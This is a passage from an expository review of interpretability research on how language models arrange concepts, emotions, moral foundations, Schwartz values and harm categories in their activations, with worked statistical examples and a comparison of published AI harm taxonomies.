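It is tempting to conclude that a model arranges concepts this way because it reasons with the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show that a simpler explanation is enough. They assume that words closer together in the WordNet tree appear near each other in text more often, after adjusting for how common each word is. They measure this with

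$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear in the same short window of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their overall probabilities. $M_{ij}$ is zero when the words co-occur only as often as chance predicts. The assumption is that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between the words in the tree, and that it is positive and falls as the distance grows. Real text fits this on average. In the curve they fitted for their main example, each extra step in the tree reduces $M$ by about 71%.

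Word2vec is an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. It builds its vectors from the main components of the table $M$. A component is a pattern of numbers that changes only in size when multiplied by the table. Components scaled by a larger factor contribute more to the vectors.

Suppose $M$ is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for flower with tree and for bird with fish, and 0.2 for any plant with any animal. These invented numbers give four components:

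| Component | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Plants against animals | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Flower against tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

For flower, the second multiplier is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1, and the third is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The broad split has a larger multiplier than the narrow ones whenever siblings co-occur more often than words from different branches. Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds for complete binary trees of any depth.

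To check the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet, under roots such as "organism" and "cognition". The main components of the word2vec vectors matched the predicted ones much better than they did after shuffling the words. The same was true of Gemma 2B's token vectors. They also generated artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied Park and colleagues' test to them. The child-minus-parent differences were again nearly perpendicular to the parents, although no language model had produced these vectors.

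The theory covers word2vec, not the training of a modern language model, and the tests excluded words with several meanings. But it means that a tidy hierarchy in a model's token vectors is mainly evidence about text. If "fraud" and "embezzlement" were neighbours under "financial crime", this might only reflect how often news reports mention them together. The model could still use the hierarchy when deciding what to refuse, but showing this requires changing its activations and checking whether its refusals change.

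### Reading and editing hierarchies in the middle layers

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, ran this kind of experiment on places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Using text such as "Tokyo is part of", they took the activations for the child, "Tokyo", from a middle layer. They then made a linear approximation of how the model turns these into the activations for the parent, "Japan", at a later layer, with each output a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. They inverted this approximation to get a direction for each parent.

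They fitted these maps on some branches of each tree and tested them on others. For places, for example, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent 75% of the time. To test whether the directions also affect outputs, they subtracted the direction for one parent from the activations and added the direction for another. In the activations for "Paris", for instance, they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany. The new parent became more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size.

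A hierarchy may be readable inside the model yet have little effect on its output. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified an organism's parent 80% of the time, but editing them changed the model's prediction only 12% of the time. A linear probe alone would not have shown this difference.

Sakata and colleagues found that reading and editing both worked best with about 150 to 250 of the 4,096 dimensions in each of Llama 3.1 8B's activations. The dimensions that mattered for editing differed between domains. A map fitted on one domain could often read parents in another, but edits based on it mostly failed. Even so, the points were arranged similarly in each domain. By one measure, the difference in shape averaged 1.88 between two domains and 4.87 between a domain and unrelated text or random vectors. A researcher studying harms would therefore probably have to fit new directions on harms,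 even if the hierarchy of harms had the same general shape as that of animals.

A further test changed only an item's direct parent and then checked the higher levels. In one success, changing the city of Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco also changed its region from Western Asia to Northern Africa and its continent from Asia to Africa. When all three levels should have changed, Llama 3.1 8B's predictions for places changed 30% of the time for the country, 56% for the region and 63% for the continent. When only the country should have changed, the region and continent stayed correct 85% of the time. These results are some evidence that the model uses related levels together. But the continent changed more often than the country, so the edit can't simply have spread upward one level at a time.

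Every item in these trees had exactly one parent. Fraud could reasonably have two, theft and deception, and the experiments don't cover that case.

### How sparse autoencoders lose broad concepts

The methods above start from a known tree. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own large dictionary of concepts, called features, by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

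The size of the dictionary affects which concepts appear. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how a feature for punctuation can split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. In another failure, called absorption, a broad feature fails to respond to some examples because a narrower feature covers them. In a model trained on children's stories, a feature for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a feature for that name.

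Absorption happens because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at once. Since "Lily" is always a female name in these stories, the Lily feature can include the female direction, and the general female feature isn't needed for that name. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the autoencoder can do this without reconstructing the activations less accurately. If absorption kept a "crime" feature from responding to fraud, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat fraud as a crime.

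Bussmann and colleagues reduce the problem by nesting dictionaries inside one another. In Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536, so the early features had to stay general. On a test of features for a word's first letter, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, while the share of variation that the autoencoder explained fell only from 72% to 70%. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run, so researchers should check a harm hierarchy found this way across several runs.

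### What researchers have tested on emotions

Most of the tree experiments used animals, places and other nouns with fairly settled categories. None reported separate results for values or harms. The evidence on evaluative words comes mainly from studies of emotions and the Schwartz values, although researchers have also looked for directions that represent moral foundations and harm categories.

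In the study where they built emotion trees from output probabilities, Okawa and colleagues also clustered the activations for the same 135 emotion words. Larger models again produced deeper hierarchies, but the groups diverged from those psychologists use. The researchers see this as an advantage of the output tree, but it could equally mean that the activations group emotions in a way psychologists don't. Okawa and colleagues give no figure for the size of the divergence.

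The clustering procedure may also be responsible. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found recognisable families of emotions in the activations of the base model Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell repeated an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions. To compute each emotion's vector, Hollowell averaged the activations on its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text. About a third of the emotions changed cluster when the algorithm started from a different random point, so the borders between even these recognisable families were not sharply defined.

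The strongest pattern was a dimension rather than a tree. The first component explained 26.7% of the variation and correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The second correlated at 0.67 with ratings of arousal, which separates excitement from calm. Hollowell doesn't count this second result as replicated because it appeared only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) also reports that emotions form a circle along these two dimensions in several models.

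Word statistics explain part of the emotion geometry, as they do for animals. In Gemma's token embeddings, which are fixed before the model processes any context, the correlation was 0.48 with pleasantness and 0.18 with arousal. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that averages of fixed word vectors could identify the emotion in a story even when the writer wasn't allowed to name it. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest contains many words that often appear near "desperate". The fixed vectors for the emotion words alone reproduced most of this result. Reading emotions from a model's activations therefore isn't enough alone to show that the model represents them in any stronger sense than a lexicon does.

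### Values expressed spontaneously and on instruction

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied the ten Schwartz values, mainly in Qwen2.5 7B. They collected answers to real users' questions, first without instructions about values and then with an instruction to prioritise one of them. For each value in each condition, they subtracted the average activation on answers that didn't express the value from the average on answers that did. This gave each value a spontaneous vector and an instructed vector.

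The two vectors for the same value pointed in partly similar directions. Han and colleagues then examined individual neurons, the small units inside each layer that add to its output. Some neurons contributed to the direction that both vectors shared, and others contributed only to the spontaneous vector or only to the instructed one. For achievement, the spontaneous-only neurons tended to respond to personal projects, effort and setbacks. For security, the instructed-only neurons tended to respond to explicit words such as "warning" and "threat".

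The shared directions arranged the values roughly as Schwartz's circle does. The circle accounted for about 60 to 70% of the variation in the arrangement of his four broad groups, and it matched the arrangement of the ten separate values better than chance would. The directions that distinguished spontaneous from instructed expression didn't form the circle. As with emotions, a comparison with fixed word vectors would help show how much of the circle comes from text statistics.

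Adding the vectors to the model's activations also raised its scores on a six-point values questionnaire, by an average of 1.74 points for the spontaneous vectors and 2.21 for the instructed ones. When Han and colleagues removed the overlap between the two kinds of vector, the gains fell to 0.47 and 1.62. The instructed vectors therefore contain something effective that the spontaneous ones lack.

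Part of each instructed vector isn't specific to its value. Subtracting each value's spontaneous vector from its instructed one gave ten differences with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Adding their average direction also made the model follow unrelated instructions better, such as marking gender correctly in a translation. Because all ten values share this direction, it makes the instructed vectors look more alike. Answers the model gives without being told what to value are therefore a better starting point for learning how it groups values by default.

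## Do moral and value concepts match psychological theory?

Once researchers have found directions for care, loyalty or security in a model, they can compare how those directions are arranged with how psychologists describe the arrangement of these concepts in people. The first arrangement is measured in angles between directions and the second in correlations between questionnaire answers, so they share no units. But both imply that some pairs of concepts are closer than others, so researchers can compare the order of closeness.

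### Comparing two tables of distances

The standard method, representational similarity analysis, lists the distance between every pair of concepts in the model and in the theory, then correlates the two lists. Moral Foundations Theory puts care and fairness in one group and loyalty and authority in another, so we can set the distance to 1 for pairs within a group and 2 for pairs across groups. The model's distances in this example are invented.

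| Pair | Theory | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Care, fairness | 1 | 0.3 |
| Loyalty, authority | 1 | 0.2 |
| Care, loyalty | 2 | 0.7 |
| Care, authority | 2 | 0.8 |
| Fairness, loyalty | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fairness, authority | 2 | 0.4 |

The correlation is 0.78, but chance could easily produce one that high. A permutation test keeps the model's distances, regroups the concepts in every possible way, and counts how many groupings fit at least as well as the theory's. Four concepts can form two pairs in only three ways. The theory's grouping fits best of the three, so the p-value (the chance of a fit this good if the grouping were random) is 1/3. The six distances are not independent, because each concept appears in three of them, and treating them as independent would give a misleadingly low p-value of about 0.07.

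The comparison also needs a ceiling, since people don't agree with each other perfectly. If the tables from two large groups of people correlate at 0.8, a model that scores 0.75 is about as close to people as the two groups are to each other. Without a ceiling, a low score could mean that the model differs from people or that the theory describes people poorly too.

### Fourteen models and five foundations

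Yu and colleagues found a direction for each moral foundation using more than 200 one-sentence scenarios per foundation, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. They averaged the model's activations on each foundation's scenarios and subtracted its average activations on breaches of ordinary social norms. They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far each post's activations lay along the matching direction.

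For all seven base models and all five foundations, the labelled posts scored higher than non-moral posts, at least in the model's best layer, but the separation was modest. In the median base model, a post about authority outscored a non-moral post 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty did so 56% of the time.

These 35 results don't show that the foundations differ from one another. If a model represented all five foundations with a single direction for serious wrongdoing, each would still stand out from the baseline.

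The base models already had these directions, and post-training changed them. Separation for care rose by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B, while separation fell by 0.09 to 0.34 on every foundation in Qwen2.5 7B. Post-training also made Llama's directions more consistent. The share of layers in which foundation posts scored below the baseline fell from 33% in the 8B base model to 4% after post-training.

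To compare the foundations with each other, Yu and colleagues contrasted them directly, two at a time. If the theory's groups held, care would lie near fairness, and loyalty, authority and sanctity would lie near one another. They found a different arrangement:

- Loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14 models, with separations of only 0.06 to 0.27.
- Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. The exceptions were the two versions of Qwen2.5 32B.
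- Sanctity stood apart from the other four in 12 models. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, its separation from authority was 0.82, compared with 0.07 between loyalty and authority.

Care and sanctity therefore each stand alone, while fairness, loyalty and authority form a group in the middle. The researchers attribute this group to training that rewards compliance. Such training may explain why the group is tighter in some post-trained models, but loyalty and authority are also close in every base model, so post-training can't be the whole cause.

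### What steering adds

Yu and colleagues also steered the models by adding or subtracting each foundation's direction at strengths of up to 20% of the activations' typical size. They gave the steered models a moral foundations questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the steered foundation rose almost linearly with steering strength.

A combination counted as a success if any one of the model's layers passed this test, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. The shifts could also be small. The reported slopes imply that the strongest push moved the score by about 0.28 points in the post-trained 8B model and 0.08 in the version before post-training. The pushes did little damage to general performance, since scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

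These results are good evidence that the directions influence answers, but they don't show that the five moral foundations can be adjusted separately. The analysis scored each direction only on its matching foundation, so adding the care direction might have raised fairness scores just as much.

A second steering test connects the foundations to Schwartz's values. Moving a model from authority towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. Across these four values and two summary scores, 64 of 84 changes (76%) went in the predicted direction, where chance would give half. The summary scores partly repeat the same answers, so there are fewer than 84 independent results. Results also varied widely between models: all six changes matched the prediction in the post-trained Mistral 7B, and none did in its base model. Human studies would also predict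 that the models' stated political views become more liberal, but this happened in only four of the 14 models.

### Six probes on 240 sentence pairs

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied six moral foundations, the sixth being liberty, in three base models from the OLMo family. For each foundation, Claude wrote 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, grammar and topic. A linear probe trained on these pairs gave the foundation's direction at every layer.

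In the 1-billion-parameter model, the directions for the six moral foundations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.26. The same procedure gave an average of 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and formality. If every pair of moral directions had a cosine of exactly 0.26, we could write each direction as a common part plus a part of its own, with the common part making up 26% of its squared length. The moral directions therefore overlap, but most of each one is specific to its foundation.

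The choice of neutral text strongly affects this number. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences instead of matched partners, the concepts' average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. Concepts can look related only because a researcher subtracted the same baseline from all of them. This could inflate the similarity between the directions that Yu and colleagues built by contrasting foundations with social norms, but not those they built by contrasting two foundations directly.

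The directions also depend on which texts represent each foundation. Reblitz-Richardson built a second set of directions in the 7B model from 30 published vignettes. The two directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations, built from the original sentences by the same method, had an average cosine of about 0.41. So directions for different foundations from the same texts were more alike, on average, than directions for the same foundation from different texts. Five vignettes per foundation give a noisy estimate, but the result is still a reason to distrust fine distinctions based on any single dataset.

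The foundations are also not the main way these activations vary. When an algorithm clustered the moral sentences' activations without seeing the labels, the clusters' agreement with the foundations peaked at 0.03, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

### Why six foundations cannot confirm two groups

When liberty is included, the theory classes care, fairness and liberty as individualizing and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this division in any model, but the test could not have confirmed it.

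There are 20 ways to choose three of the six foundations but only ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, because choosing care, fairness and liberty gives the same division as choosing the other three. Even if the theory's division fitted best, a randomly chosen one would match it one time in ten, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, above the 0.05 threshold researchers usually require.

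In layer 7 of the 1B model, for example, the published cosines average 0.265 within the theory's groups and 0.260 between them. The theory's division ranks fourth of all ten by this difference, which gives a p-value of 0.40. The top division groups care, fairness and loyalty together, which no theory predicts, and its difference is only slightly larger than that of the second.

The theory's division ranked fourth or lower at every layer of this model. This is some evidence against a strong division, but the test could easily miss a weak one. Using eight concepts would help, because they can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.029. The five foundations that Yu and colleagues used can be divided into groups of two and three in only ten ways, so no single model could settle the question there either. Their evidence is stronger because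 the same pattern recurs across models, although a base model and its post-trained version aren't independent.

### How far the two studies conflict

The studies disagree most obviously about sanctity. Yu and colleagues found it isolated, whereas Reblitz-Richardson reports that it shared a cluster with care at 10 of 16 layers and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. The studies used different models, comparison texts and measures. One measured how well a direction separates Reddit posts, and the other measured the angle between two directions.

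The layer 7 cosines show much the same arrangement that Yu and colleagues describe, with a group of related foundations and two outliers. Loyalty and authority are the closest pair, at 0.33, and fairness is closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). The outliers are care and sanctity, which have the lowest average similarity to the other foundations, at 0.23 and 0.24.

The care–sanctity cluster may therefore be an artefact of grouping. When an algorithm has to divide six items and four of them are fairly similar, it can put the other two together even if they aren't close. At layer 7, care and sanctity have a cosine of 0.23, which is below average. But layer 7 isn't one of the ten layers where they paired up, so this explanation needs checking on those layers. The cosines also differ by only a few hundredths.

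A third study, *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026), did find some sign of the individualizing and binding groups. It used the revised theory, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality, and grouped equality with care and proportionality with the binding foundations. In two models, the similarity between directions built from average activations was 0.04 to 0.10 higher within these groups than between them.

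This could explain why fairness lies near authority in the other studies, if much of what people label as fairness is about getting what one deserves. The result is only suggestive, because six foundations can be split into groups of two and four in only 15 ways, so here too a permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.067.

### Several foundations or one dimension of harm?

Yu and colleagues conclude that their results support pluralism, the view that morality has several separate foundations, over Schein and Gray's harm theory. The results do count against the simplest harm model, in which every foundation has the same direction. That model predicts an average cosine of 1, and Reblitz-Richardson found 0.26.

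But Schein and Gray's theory allows for distinct foundations, as long as perceived harm drives condemnation. Yu and colleagues list how their directions relate to the harm theory as an open question.

The component that the six directions share could be harm, or it could be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more upsetting than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues offer some evidence against a simple effect of tone. Compared with their social-norm scenarios, their loyalty scenarios used more positive language and their authority scenarios used more negative language, so the foundations don't share one negative tone.

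A better test would be to build a harm direction from harmful events that nobody caused, such as floods, and remove it from the model's activations. The result would support the harm theory if the model then no longer labeled cruelty, disloyalty or impurity as wrong, and it would support pluralism if only the labeling of cruelty changed.

Moral foundations don't seem to account for everything moral that a model represents. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as when a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for those two foundations explained about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Much of the rest probably reflects the dilemmas' narrative style.

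### When answers follow Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory makes a more detailed prediction, because it specifies the order of values around a circle. In people, this order shows up in correlations. Someone who cares a lot about tradition usually also cares about conformity and cares less about stimulation. To test a model for the same pattern, a researcher needs many sets of answers from it that differ from one another, as different people's answers do.

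Rozen and colleagues produced this variety with five kinds of prompt. For each kind, they computed the correlations between the 19 values and placed the values on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together. They then rotated and scaled each map to fit a map based on data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The misfit is the sum of squared distances between matching points, so 0 would mean identical maps.

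| Prompt | Range of misfit across six models and two temperatures |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A short character description written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| One value to hold, such as obeying all rules and laws | 0.10–0.23 |

When given only the questionnaire, models gave answers that varied little between runs and sometimes contradicted each other on questions about the same value. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first (people rank it 16th) and caring for close others 18th (people rank it first).

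Giving the model one value to hold produced the human pattern in all six models. The prompt mentioned nothing about the other 18 values, but the model scored the anchor's neighbours on the circle high and its opposites low. In most models the average scores followed a sine wave around the circle. That is enough to produce the circle of correlations. Suppose a value at angle $\theta_i$ gets a score of $\cos(\theta_i - a)$ when the anchor is at angle $a$. Over anchors spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values is

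$$r_{ij} = \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

which is 1 for values at the same point and −1 for opposites.

This shows that the models can work out which values tend to go together in a person, but not that they hold values arranged this way themselves, since the structure mostly disappeared when they answered without an assigned character. The theory and its questionnaires are also widely published, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of the circle. The Gemma 2 models needed less detail about the character than the others did. Given only a title and surname, they had a misfit between 0.12 and 0.23.

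The human ranking of values that Rozen and colleagues used correlated at 0.79 with one from the European Social Survey, which gives a rough ceiling for models. Models that were given a value to hold correlated with the same human ranking at 0.75 to 0.85, about as closely as the other human sample did, although the survey comparison appears to cover only ten broad values.

### The circle inside the model

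Newer studies look for the circle in the model's activations instead of its questionnaire answers. For each of 20 values, Abootorabi and colleagues built a direction from 200 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair expressing the value and the other neutral. The 20 values divide the circle into steps of 18 degrees, so the theory's similarity between two values $k$ steps apart is $\cos(18k°)$.

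In the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, subtracting average activations gave directions whose similarities to one another correlated at 0.46 with those the theory predicts. A variant that uses a sparse autoencoder reached 0.51. After instruction tuning, these correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33. The circle was generally clearer in larger models of the same family, but stronger models did not always score higher across families. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.38, below Qwen3.5 4B at 0.41.

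The method used to find a direction mattered more than the model. Abootorabi and colleagues also tried three methods that search for a vector that makes the desired answers more likely. These steered the target value about as well as the methods based on average activations, but their correlations with the circle in the base model were only 0.03 to 0.12. A direction can change a model's answers about security without reflecting how the model relates security to other values. Only the methods based on average activations also tended to raise a value's neighbours and lower its opposites.

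The reported p-value for the 0.51 is below one in ten trillion, but its calculation appears to treat the 190 pairs of values as independent, although they come from only 20 values. Shuffling the values around the circle would give a fairer p-value. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which uses the circle to help detect values in text, includes a control of this kind that keeps the circular shape and randomizes the order.

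A correlation of 0.51 also looks better beside human data. *Value Faces* (2026) rated the values that people showed in their conversations. Ratings of neighbouring values had an average correlation of 0.26, and ratings of opposite values had one of −0.17. Across all pairs of values, closeness on the circle correlated with similarity of ratings at 0.54. People's conversations therefore also follow the circle only loosely, although the measures differ.

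Other evidence for the circle is less direct. Han and colleagues found ten value directions shared by spontaneous and instructed answers. Two components captured 72.5% of the variation among these directions, and a perfect circle needs only two dimensions. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a score of 0.75 out of 1 for circular order, but in a model specially trained to judge values. Word statistics might also produce some of this structure, as they do for animals and emotions.

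Comparing a model's values with Schwartz's theory can't reveal values that the theory leaves out. For example, the rationality factor that Ye and colleagues derived from model outputs correlated below 0.5 with all of Schwartz's values.

### How a circle turns into a tree

A tree-building method returns a tree even when the concepts it is given are arranged in a circle. Schwartz's four broad groups of values illustrate this. Their order around the circle is openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement, so neighbouring groups are one step apart and opposite groups are two steps apart.

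A common algorithm joins the two closest items into a group, treats the group as one item, and repeats. It measures the distance between two groups as the average distance between their members. Here, four pairs tie for closest. Suppose the algorithm joins openness with self-transcendence. Conservation and self-enhancement are then the closest pair, so it joins those next. The average distance between the two groups is 1.5, and the algorithm joins them last.

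| Pair | Steps on the circle | Distance at which the tree joins them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness, self-transcendence | 1 | 1 |
| Conservation, self-enhancement | 1 | 1 |
| Self-transcendence, conservation | 1 | 1.5 |
| Self-enhancement, openness | 1 | 1.5 |
| Openness, conservation | 2 | 1.5 |
| Self-transcendence, self-enhancement | 2 | 1.5 |

The resulting tree places self-transcendence and conservation, which are neighbours, no closer together than openness and conservation, which are opposites, even though its two branches look sensible. Its distances correlate with the true ones at only 0.5. If the algorithm had broken the first tie differently, it could have grouped openness with self-enhancement instead, and that tree would fit equally well.

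The Schwartz values can also be arranged as a tree. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes a hierarchy that first divides outcomes for oneself from outcomes for others. This is a reasonable place to divide the circle of values, but the division is not a real gap. A developer who thought it was might expect training on openness to have no effect on self-transcendence because the two are on different branches, even though they are adjacent on the circle.

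Researchers can guard against this by checking how well the tree reproduces the original distances and whether its branches stay the same when the data change slightly. They can also compare how well a circle and a tree fit the same data. With the two best methods in Qwen3.5 9B, Abootorabi and colleagues found that the directions fitted the circle better than Schwartz's hierarchy (0.51 to 0.39 and 0.46 to 0.34). With another method, the hierarchy fitted slightly better (0.30 to 0.27). The hierarchy is derived from the circle, so their predictions overlap, and the comparison only mildly favours the circle.

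A circular arrangement can also match Schwartz's by chance. Four items have only three distinct orders around a circle, so a random arrangement of the four broad groups matches his order a third of the time. Ten values have 181,440 distinct orders, so a match on all ten is far more convincing.

### Cultures and languages

In Atari and colleagues' cross-cultural data, the relations between moral foundations vary between societies, and in some non-Western samples fairness isn't consistently close to care. A model that puts fairness near authority therefore departs from the standard theory but might resemble some populations. A researcher with a table of distances between the foundations for each population could check which population the model matches best.

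There is little evidence on the models' side. Yu and colleagues included models from Western and Chinese developers but used only English text. In their steering test on Schwartz's values, three Qwen2.5 base models and all four Llama models matched every prediction, while two Qwen3 models mostly failed, so the developer's country doesn't explain the difference.

Rozen and colleagues used surnames from five ethnic groups but compared every model with a single human map, reasoning that the circular arrangement of values is probably stable across populations even where rankings differ. If so, the language of a prompt should affect which values a model ranks highest more than it affects how the model arranges them. Giving the same questionnaire and value prompts in several languages would test this.

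## Do harm categories match published harm lists?

Published harm lists are a less stable standard for comparison than psychological theories. Their compilers worked from laws, company policies and earlier lists, and mostly weren't trying to find out how people group harms. The lists also disagree with each other, so no model's categories can match all of them.

### Where four lists put fraud

Published harm lists differ in how they would classify a request for help with fake invoices. AILuminate treats fraud as a nonviolent crime, in the same category as theft. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 15 categories that groups scams with academic dishonesty and spam, and puts property crime elsewhere. BeaverTails, a dataset for training safer models, groups financial crime with property crime and theft, according to Ai2's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation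 Models*. CatQA, a set of harmful questions that researchers use to probe models, divides fraud between two of its 11 categories.

| List | Category for fraud | What else is in it | Where theft goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Nonviolent crimes | Drug crimes, hacking | The same category |
| BeaverTails | Financial crime, property crime, theft | Theft | The same category |
| HarmProfile | Fraud and deception | Academic dishonesty, spam | Illicit activity |
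| CatQA | Economic harm, or fraud and deception | Market manipulation, or false advertising | Illegal activity |

If a model's direction for fraud lay close to its direction for theft, that would match AILuminate's grouping but not HarmProfile's. The published lists also differ on where threats belong. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which maps the categories of 11 safety filters onto a single list, moves the threatening harassment category in OpenAI's moderation filter to violence, while AILuminate puts threats under nonviolent crimes.

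The lists differ partly because they have different purposes. AILuminate is for grading a chatbot's responses, and Ghosh and colleagues say its taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) records what governments and companies name as risks, in order to compare their rules. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turns that list into a test covering 314 risks at four levels, taken from eight government frameworks and 16 company policies.

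Purpose also affects what counts as harmful. CatQA includes tax and retirement planning as kinds of "tailored financial advice", while AILuminate accepts financial advice if the response includes a disclaimer. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports that the field still lacks a full consensus on safety categories. Several developers have adopted the MLCommons list, but others keep their own.

### Harms that general lists leave out

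A model could match a general list of harms perfectly and still lack concepts that matter to the people it harms. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) started from the experiences of people with disabilities. More than 100 of them took part in five workshops, and disabled contributors to the list could veto any category they didn't recognise as a real harm.

The resulting list has 12 categories in five groups:

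- harmful advice, which covers physical danger, lost opportunities, and pressure to hide a disability
- representational harms, which cover dehumanisation, stereotyping, erasure, worse service, and pity or glorification
- reinforcement of harmful patterns, either in neurodivergent users or in users with mental health conditions
- denial of human rights
- digital strain, such as a very long or inconsistently formatted answer that overloads a reader with dyslexia

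AILuminate covers some of this in its hate category, which includes dehumanising people for sensitive personal characteristics. But a pitying answer need not demean anyone, and a long answer breaks none of AILuminate's rules. For example, one user with agoraphobia asked for everything that could go wrong outdoors, and the full list they received fed their anxiety. Ghosh and colleagues discuss bias only as a hazard for future versions of AILuminate to cover.

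Kim and colleagues then had raters with disabilities judge 525 responses from three models. Stereotyping made up 42% of the responses that both raters called harmful. The models also gave harmful responses to 13.9% of the ordinary questions, which were not meant to provoke harm.

However, the two raters who judged each response disagreed 27% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.31 and fell to 0.09 for pity. This limits how closely any model can be expected to match the raters. A model whose boundary for pity differs from one rater's may still match another's.

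### One direction for 55 harms?

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to find harm categories inside a model. They trained a linear probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, which include racial hate, employment scams, weapons and tax planning. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary requests in Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The probes read activations from the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B and averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data.

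The 55 probes gave 55 directions per layer. To see how different they were, Shah and colleagues calculated how many components they needed to reproduce 95% of the directions' total squared length. This number, $K$, is the smallest $m$ for which

$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2 \ge 0.95\,(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2),$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the strength of the strongest component, $\sigma_2$ that of the next, and so on. If the 55 directions were all perpendicular and equally long, $K$ would be 53. In every layer but one, it was 1. Results for Qwen2 7B were similar, though a single component explained less of the total.

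The design could produce this result even if the model distinguished fraud from racial hate perfectly. Every probe compared CatQA prompts about one harm with safe prompts from Alpaca, so each direction includes whatever separates the two datasets in general.

Suppose that general difference moves the activations 10 units in one direction, and each harm adds 2 units in a direction perpendicular to all the others. Any two of the resulting directions have a cosine similarity of 100/104 = 0.96. The first component accounts for 5,504/5,720 = 96% of the total squared length, so $K$ is 1. But after we remove the 10 units they share, the directions for the 55 harms are all perpendicular to one another.

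The 10 shared units might represent harm, but they might also represent style. Llorente-Saguer (2026) reports in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, another widely used set, all end in a full stop, whereas Alpaca's usually don't, so punctuation alone separates the two sets almost perfectly. CatQA also differs from Alpaca in form, since it consists mostly of questions.

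Some of Shah and colleagues' own results also suggest this. They searched other texts for the words that the probes scored highest. The weapons probe gave "the" a score of 0.94, and so did the data-theft probe at another layer. Both probes also gave high scores to "Halifax" and "Fairfield". Tax planning shares the common direction, though most people wouldn't call it harmful.

The 90% accuracy isn't conclusive, because the held-out data came from the same two sources. When Shah and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on harmful prompts from HarmBench and on school maths problems, accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten prompts per category is also very few. A probe can separate 20 prompts in many ways, and it will tend to use the easiest.

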